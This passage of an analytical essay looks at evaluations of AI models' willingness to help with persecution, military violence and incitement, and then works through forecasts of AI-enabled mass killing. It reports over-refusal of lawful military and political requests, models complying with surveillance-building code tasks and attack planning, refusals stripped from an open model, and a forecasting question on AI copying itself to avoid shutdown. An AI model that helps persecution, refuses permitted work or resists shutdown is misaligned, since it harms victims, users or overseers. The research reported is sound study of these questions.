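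The AI systems appeared to do better than most of Milgram's volunteers or the men at Józefów, but answering a question is a much smaller step than killing, and a single blunt question is unusually easy to recognise as criminal. Mavi and colleagues found more weaknesses when prompts used technical language or asked for code.

The political scientist Andrew Hall, in *The Dictatorship Eval*, tested requests closer to the work of a repressive government. In March 2026 he gave five models 138 scenarios, including requests to build surveillance systems and target critics. When he asked directly, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every request and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%.

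By contrast, all five models complied almost every time when Hall asked for a routine change to a program and only the surrounding code revealed the program's purpose. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social-credit database. In a rare exception, Claude declined to improve software for identifying political dissidents and disrupting their activities.

Hall's coding test is probably the best guide to how AI would take part in persecution. Police software such as the platform in Xinjiang takes many routine programming jobs to build, and a few refusals would not stop it. If a model turned down 5% of 200 jobs, the engineers would have to do only ten themselves.

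Some refusals also come with information related to the harmful request. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT declined to help suppress dissidents and then described how surveillance systems could find the organisers of protests. The description was general, so this is only weak evidence that the model would be of practical help.

Results on incitement vary by company. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* tested whether models would try to persuade people to support extreme acts. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried when an act was clearly harmful. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all requests, including some about mass murder. The tests counted attempts, not how many people changed their minds, so they cannot show how much such propaganda would add to a campaign.

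Testers posing as 13-year-old boys found weaker safeguards in ordinary chatbots. In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN asked ten chatbots about planning school shootings, assassinations and synagogue bombings, and eight would help, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Such help matters more for lone attackers than for governments, which already have people who know how to plan violence.

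Military tests differ because a refusal does not always protect civilians. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested a range of models on 136 combat scenarios and scored how well their answers followed the laws of war.

| Model | Share of scenarios refused | Legal compliance score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.1% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18.4% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 2.9% | 79.0% |

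GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude but had a lower legal score. No model refused any scenario set in post-Soviet Eurasia, although the violence in those scenarios was as severe as elsewhere. A refusal rate measured on one conflict may therefore poorly predict the rate for another.

All these refusal tests probably overstate how often AI would refuse in a real campaign. The researchers used the models much as the public does, but a government planning a massacre could use a version with fewer restrictions.

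### Who decides what a model refuses

An AI model's refusals depend largely on who trains and runs it, whereas a soldier's reluctance to kill is the soldier's own. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with identical requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the country. Models from Chinese developers refused 86% of requests about China and 24% of requests about foreign countries. They were more likely to refuse help with organising people than with expressing an opinion, even when the activity supported the government. American models refused 23% of requests about China and none about foreign countries.

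These refusals would protect a government from its citizens, but not citizens from their government. Liu and colleagues cannot tell whether the refusals come from regulation, training data or companies' caution, but the effect on a protester would be the same in each case.

Models from many developers also tend to refuse to help people break rules, even unjust ones. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison (2026) collected 14,650 responses to requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4% of the requests, often after acknowledging the reasons for breaking the rule. Some of the policemen in Browning's study let people hide or escape. A model that behaved like those Pattison tested might obstruct such rescues, even if it refused an explicit request to plan a massacre. But hiding someone from a death squad is very different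 from evading an unfair rule, and models would probably make more exceptions when a life was plainly at stake.

The organisation that deploys a model can change its behaviour without retraining it. *AuAu* (2026) tested 17 models from the United States, Europe, Russia and China and found that simple authoritarian instructions from the deployer greatly strengthened their authoritarian tendencies. Only two resisted. A model's country of origin did not predict how authoritarian it was before it received the instructions.

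Armies have their own reasons for wanting AI models to refuse less often. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of models' knowledge of military law and doctrine, treats refusal as a failure because it can leave a soldier without an answer on matters such as the treatment of detainees. The models answered 81% to 95% of the questions correctly and refused fewer than 2%.

In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models on 221 harder questions, which US Army veterans had written to be realistic and legitimate. The models refused between 26% and 98% of them. The researchers' company, EdgeRunner AI, develops military models and so has a commercial interest in showing that refusals are a problem. It then altered a military model based on an openly released OpenAI model, which raised the share of questions answered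 from 3% to 69.5% with little loss of performance on other military tasks.

The result shows that anyone with a copy of an open model can remove many of its refusals, and the developer has no control over copies that people have already downloaded. ADL, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, raises the same concern about people who adapt open models to spread hatred. The questions in the experiment were lawful, so the result does not show that the altered model would help with atrocities.

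Developers can strengthen refusals as well as weaken them. Hall reports in his newsletter, Free Systems, that Anthropic now uses his scenarios to train and evaluate its models, and that Claude Opus 4.8 did better on them than earlier versions. Some of that improvement may be specific to the scenarios, and Hall wants future ones kept secret until after testing. He also expects that the head of an AI company or a powerful official will always be able to bypass a model's safeguards.

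## Putting a probability on AI-enabled mass violence

Nobody has measured how much AI raises or lowers the risk of mass killing. Researchers have counted how often people and software refuse harmful requests and how many dissidents police arrest after installing cameras, but they haven't converted those counts into a change in the probability that a mass killing begins. An analyst can still make an estimate by starting from tested forecasts and adding the effect of AI as an explicit assumption. The arithmetic is easy, and most mistakes come from how the question is worded.

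### Defining the event

Nobody can estimate the probability of AI-enabled mass violence without first settling what counts, where and by when. For example, the Early Warning Project's 7.5% for India in 2025–26 is the chance that a new mass killing, by the project's definition, begins there by 31 December 2026.

*The red flags all around us*, an editorial in the Indian newspaper DT Next, points out that the project's term "intrastate mass killings" may suggest only state-backed violence, although the project also counts killing by rebels and militias. An analyst concerned only with killing by the government needs a lower number. If the state accounted for two-thirds of India's risk, which is a guess, that number would be 5%.

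The ranking came out in December 2025, halfway through its two-year window. If no onset had occurred by 5 December 2026 and the daily risk was constant, the chance of one in the remaining 26 days was only about 0.3%. The example below uses 7.5% as the risk over a full two years.

The analyst then splits her question into three:

1. Does a mass killing begin?
2. If it does, is AI materially used?
3. Did AI change whether it happened, or how many people died?

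She needs to define "materially" beforehand. She could require that AI did a large share of at least one task, such as finding victims or choosing targets, so that an officer's use of a chatbot to translate a leaflet would not count. The massacre in El Fasher took place with little or no AI. In another war, AI might meet this test without changing who was killed, if it drew up every list of victims for a government that would have killed the same people using paper files.

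### A worked estimate for India

A forecaster who knew nothing about a country would start from the base rate of 1.4% a year, or about 2.8% over two years. That rate is uncertain, since the Early Warning Project put it at just over 1% in its 2019–20 edition. For India, the project's model already adjusts for population, past killing, political conditions and other factors, so its 7.5% estimate replaces the base rate.

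The next step is to adjust for AI by multiplying the odds. Multiplying the probability itself can give a result above 100%, since a 75% risk times 1.5 is 112.5%. India's 7.5% probability is equivalent to odds of 0.075 / 0.925 = 0.0811. If AI multiplies the odds by 1.5, they become 0.1216, and the probability is 0.1216 / 1.1216, or 10.8%. If AI multiplies them by 0.8, they become 0.0649, and the probability is 6.1%.

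Both multipliers are assumptions, and no study has estimated either of them for India or anywhere else. The 1.5 represents a world in which AI weakens courts and makes reluctant soldiers and officials easier to replace. The 0.8 represents one in which the police use surveillance to arrest people whom the army would otherwise have killed. The table is also based on the assumption that AI would play a material part in 80% of any mass killings that began.

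| | AI multiplies the odds by 0.8 | AI has no effect on the odds | AI multiplies the odds by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mass killing begins | 6.1% | 7.5% | 10.8% |
| One begins and AI is materially used | 4.9% | 6.0% | 8.7% |
| Net change due to AI, in percentage points | −1.4 | 0 | +3.3 |

In the first column, AI makes mass killing rarer but still helps carry out four in five of the campaigns that happen. An investigator who correctly found AI in all of those AI-assisted campaigns would still be wrong to conclude that it had raised the risk. The 3.3 points in the last column are a net figure, so AI might have added 5 points by causing some onsets and removed 1.7 by preventing others.

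If the analyst wants a single number, she can take a weighted average of the columns. A weight of one half on the middle column and one quarter on each of the others gives 8.0%, barely above her starting figure.

The multiplier should cover only the effects of AI that the model's variables miss. Those variables include censorship and political killings, and a government may already be using AI for both, so the 7.5% may already include some of AI's effect. The multiplier also has to estimate a causal effect, and the Early Warning Project warns that the model's weights are not causal estimates.

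She should also not give a separate multiplier to each of the seven predictors that AI might affect. Seven modest multipliers of 1.3 would together multiply the odds by 6.3 and raise India's risk to 34%. But many of the effects overlap (a ruler who no longer needs his soldiers probably also has less to fear from a coup), and some lower the risk.

The starting figure is at least as uncertain as the effect of AI. The model estimates a risk of 1.6% for the average country, while the historical rate is 2.8%. If the historical rate is right and the model is too low by the same proportion for every country, India's risk before any adjustment for AI is 12.6%. If the model is too high by as much as the past decade's count of onsets suggests (about eight, where it implied 13), that risk is about 5%. Combining these figures with the two multipliers gives a fair estimate for India of about 8%, and plausibly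 anywhere from roughly 4% to 18%. Using a starting figure for the wrong period can cause a larger error. Hazlett found that such a mismatch in Harff's model overstated the yearly risk about eightfold.

### Deciding in advance what would change the estimate

After an alarming event, almost any probability estimate can seem too low. Analysts can guard against overreacting by writing down beforehand which events would change their estimate, and by how much.

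Suppose she watches for an order telling the police to produce automated lists of residents by religion. She judges that 20% of governments heading for mass killing would give such an order within the two years, compared with 5% of similar governments that were not. Because the order would be four times as likely before a mass killing as otherwise, seeing it would multiply the odds by four, raising a country's risk from 7.5% to about 24%.

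If the order never comes, the odds should be multiplied by the ratio of 80% to 95%, which lowers the risk to 6.4%. The two results must average to the original 7.5% when weighted by the 6% chance that the order comes and the 94% chance that it doesn't. An analyst who plans to raise her estimate if the order comes, but leave it unchanged otherwise, has a starting estimate that is too low by her own reasoning.

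Forecasts of smaller atrocities could be checked more often. Ulfelder suggested forecasting the onset of significant killing in places where it was not already happening, using a threshold such as 25 noncombatants killed in three months or 100 in a year. He thought this might also leave more time to prevent something larger. He did not think anyone could forecast specific incidents.

### How long a worldwide change would take to show

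If AI were making mass killing more common, the yearly count of onsets should eventually rise. At an average risk of 1.4% per country per year, about 2.35 onsets are expected each year across 168 countries. If onsets happen independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events, and its standard deviation is the square root of the expected number. The standard deviation is therefore two when four onsets are expected and eight when the expected number is 64.

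Let λ be the old yearly rate, r the proportional rise and T the number of years. The extra onsets reach two standard deviations when

r × λ × T = 2 × √(λ × T), which gives T = 4 / (λ × r²)

For a 25% rise, T is 4 / (2.35 × 0.0625), or about 27 years. In that time, the old rate would have produced 64 onsets and the new one 80. For a doubling, T is only about two years. The recent rate has been closer to 0.8 onsets a year, which makes T longer in both cases.

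| Rise in onsets | Years needed at 2.35 a year | Years needed at 0.8 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 27 | 80 |
| 50% | 7 | 20 |
| 100% | 1.7 | 5 |

These times are optimistic because they mark when the expected count reaches two standard deviations above the old expected count, and the real count would fall short of that by chance about half the time. A researcher would have to wait nearly 60 years for an 80% chance of seeing a 25% rise at the higher rate. Wars and uprisings also spread between neighbours, so onsets come in clusters, which makes the count noisier than the Poisson model allows. The Early Warning Project can also take years to record an onset.

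The lack of a visible trend is decent evidence that AI has not multiplied the rate several times, but it is almost no help in judging whether the rate has risen by a quarter. A fall of a quarter would take at least as long to detect from the count. If the count did rise, there would be many possible explanations besides AI, including weaker outside pressure on governments.

A rise would be detectable sooner if the events were more frequent. If, hypothetically, the world had 20 new outbreaks a year of the smaller kind that Ulfelder proposed, a 25% rise would reach two standard deviations in about three years.

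### The number of deaths

Onset counts don't measure how many people die, and a few cases account for much of the death toll. The episodes on Harff's list range from thousands of victims to millions, with an average of roughly 240,000 to 440,000. Cambodia alone accounts for about a sixth of all the deaths.

Deaths from terrorism in the United States are even more concentrated in a few attacks. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, politically motivated killers murdered 3,577 people there between 1975 and 2025, and more than 88% of them died in two attacks, the Oklahoma City bombing and 11 September 2001. The average is 70 deaths a year, but without those two attacks it would be fewer than nine. Even with plenty of data, an estimate based only on the quiet years would have been too low by a factor of about eight.

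Suppose that of 100 mass killings, 80 kill 5,000 people each, 18 kill 100,000 each and two kill 2 million each. Together they cause 6.2 million deaths, and the two largest account for about 65% of them. The average is 62,000 deaths, although most of the killings cause 5,000.

If AI made mass killing 25% more common without changing the size of campaigns, deaths would rise by 25%. If it instead turned one of the 18 campaigns into another that killed 2 million, deaths would rise by 31% with no change in the number of campaigns. Hardly anyone would notice the second change for decades, because with eight onsets in ten years, the chance of seeing no campaign of the largest size would fall only from 85% to 78%.

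AI could plausibly make some campaigns of mass killing larger, because some past campaigns were limited by how fast people could find victims and how many were willing to kill them. It could also make some campaigns smaller, if it helped a government identify the particular opponents it wanted to target. The evidence is too thin to put a number on either effect. An analyst should therefore estimate scale separately, as the chance that a mass killing passes 10,000 deaths, or 100,000, once it has begun. Multiplying the risk of onset by an average death toll would hide the most uncertain part of the estimate.

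### Killing without a state, or without people in charge

The 1.4% base rate reflects violence by armies, militias and rebel groups, all of which needed many people. It offers little guidance on the risk from an AI system that kills on its own initiative, and not much more on the risk from a handful of people who use AI to build a weapon. Small groups have killed thousands, as the 19 hijackers did in 2001, but none has killed hundreds of thousands.

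AI-enabled mass violence has no past cases, so the historical record provides little evidence about its probability. Suppose AI systems have been capable enough to matter for three years. Even if the true risk were 63% a year, three years without a case would occur about 5% of the time. The record therefore rules out very little, but it does not support a high estimate either.

Forecasters have tried to fill the gap by asking people for estimates. The largest exercise was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a strong record on short-range questions. Participants forecast dozens of questions, wrote out their reasons, argued in teams, and could earn money for persuading others. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treated the results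 as the best available estimates for engineered pandemics, with the caveat that the two groups disagreed substantially.

In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The table combines figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and its *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

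| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Experts gave extinction caused by AI a probability about eight times the one superforecasters gave it. Four months of argument changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed and faced little risk of being proved wrong soon. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

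Neither group was a neutral sample. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meeting, and many members of that movement worry about AI. According to a reader's comment on the institute's announcement, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out.

The wording of the question can matter more than who answers it. In a survey of the public about extinction risk, estimates were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds ("1 in X") instead of a percentage. People shown a percentage scale seem to pick from the numbers on it, and 1% already feels small. An institute employee thought that superforecasters and experts would be less affected, but nobody had tested this.

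In a 2023 follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that after eight weeks the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, down from 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, up from 0.10%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

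They looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change one side's forecast. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but even that answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides on average. The sceptics wanted demonstrations of harm and gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. They also expected the world to change slowly. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045. The two sides' forecasts for the next thousand years were close, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance of a severe outcome, such as extinction or a collapse in population or well-being, and the worried group giving 40%.

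The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 short-range questions from the tournament that had settled. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern over the following period, with superforecasters underestimating progress the most.

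In the tournament, accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with a person's view of long-run risk, so the data don't show that the superforecasters were also wrong about the danger. There is a narrower reason to raise their estimate of extinction from AI. They had said it would more than quadruple, to above 1.5%, if human-level or economically transformative AI arrived by 2070, which they thought unlikely at the time. Given the progress of 2025 and 2026, the higher figure is probably closer to what their reasoning implies.

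Newer forecasts are closer to the superforecasters' numbers than to the highest ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites an expert panel that put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The panel was asked about AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

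Surveys of AI researchers tend to produce higher figures, but the questions differ. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome if AI could outperform people at every task. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety research were the least concerned. Reading the research may make people more concerned, or concerned people may be more likely to read it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier development, a preference someone could hold whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

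None of these numbers measures the probability of AI-enabled mass violence. The tournament's threshold was 10% of humanity, or more than 800 million people, while a mass killing begins at 1,000 deaths. An AI system or a small group that killed 50,000 people would fall below the tournament's threshold. The tournament also counted accidents, which are not deliberate killing. So an analyst should not add the 2% to India's 8%, or use either figure to adjust the other.

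It is better to report both groups' figures, with their reasons, than to average the figures, because the result would depend more on the choice of formula than on any evidence. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds, which many forecasters prefer, corresponds to a probability of 1.7%.

AI forecasters may eventually help. The institute's 2026 dashboard tracks catastrophic risks using estimates from several leading models, but nobody can yet check those estimates for events that have never happened. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that nobody yet knows how well AI systems' skill on ordinary questions carries over to conditional forecasts. A multiplier for AI in India is a conditional forecast because it compares the risk with AI to the risk without it, and researchers can observe only one of those cases.

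### Probabilities and warnings

Some critics think putting a probability on such events does more harm than good. The statistician Nassim Taleb and two co-authors argued in 2022 that single-number forecasts are misleading when rare, extreme events cause most of the harm, as is true of deaths from mass killings. Philip Tetlock and two colleagues replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that people can improve probability estimates while also raising awareness of systemic risk. The tournament's researchers, including Tetlock, acknowledge that even skilled forecasters have limited ability to predict rare or unprecedented events.

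For state-led killing in a named country, an analyst can give a probability and a range, because there are decades of cases to base them on. For an AI system acting alone, she can also describe how it could happen, report how far the experts disagree, and list the safeguards worth having even if the lowest estimate is right. Several sceptics in the 2023 exercise would probably accept this approach. One regarded a 1% risk as high, and another saw no reason for policy to differ whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%.

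Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, makes fun of the habit of replacing a complicated question with one invented number. One of his examples is an estimate by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, that the chance of AI killing everyone is over 10%. The complaint is fair when a number is given without a defined event, a date and its assumptions, because readers then have nothing specific to disagree with.

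### Dismissal and exaggeration

Mass violence begins so rarely that a forecaster who always dismisses the risk can look accurate for years. Assigning a probability of zero because there is no precedent is worse, because zero odds stay at zero however strong the new evidence is. The AI scientist Yann LeCun reportedly thinks the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI is effectively zero. Taken literally, that estimate could not change even after a serious incident. An estimate of one in 100,000 would express nearly the same confidence and could still be updated.

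Exaggerated forecasts often start as copying errors. Clarion India's *India Faces High Risk of Large-scale Violence, Warns US Holocaust Museum* reported the Early Warning Project's 7.5% as "a 75 per cent chance". The error, which looks like a misplaced decimal point, multiplies the odds by 37. By comparison, autocracy, one of the strongest factors in Harff's model, multiplies the odds of genocide in a crisis by 3.4, which would raise India's 7.5% to about 22%.

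Restating a risk estimate can also inflate it by changing the event it refers to. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance that things go "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilisation at between 10% and 25%. The Forecasting Research Institute described his estimate as a 25% chance of human extinction. That description drops the lower end of his range and substitutes a much worse event, since many disasters on the scale of civilisation would leave survivors.
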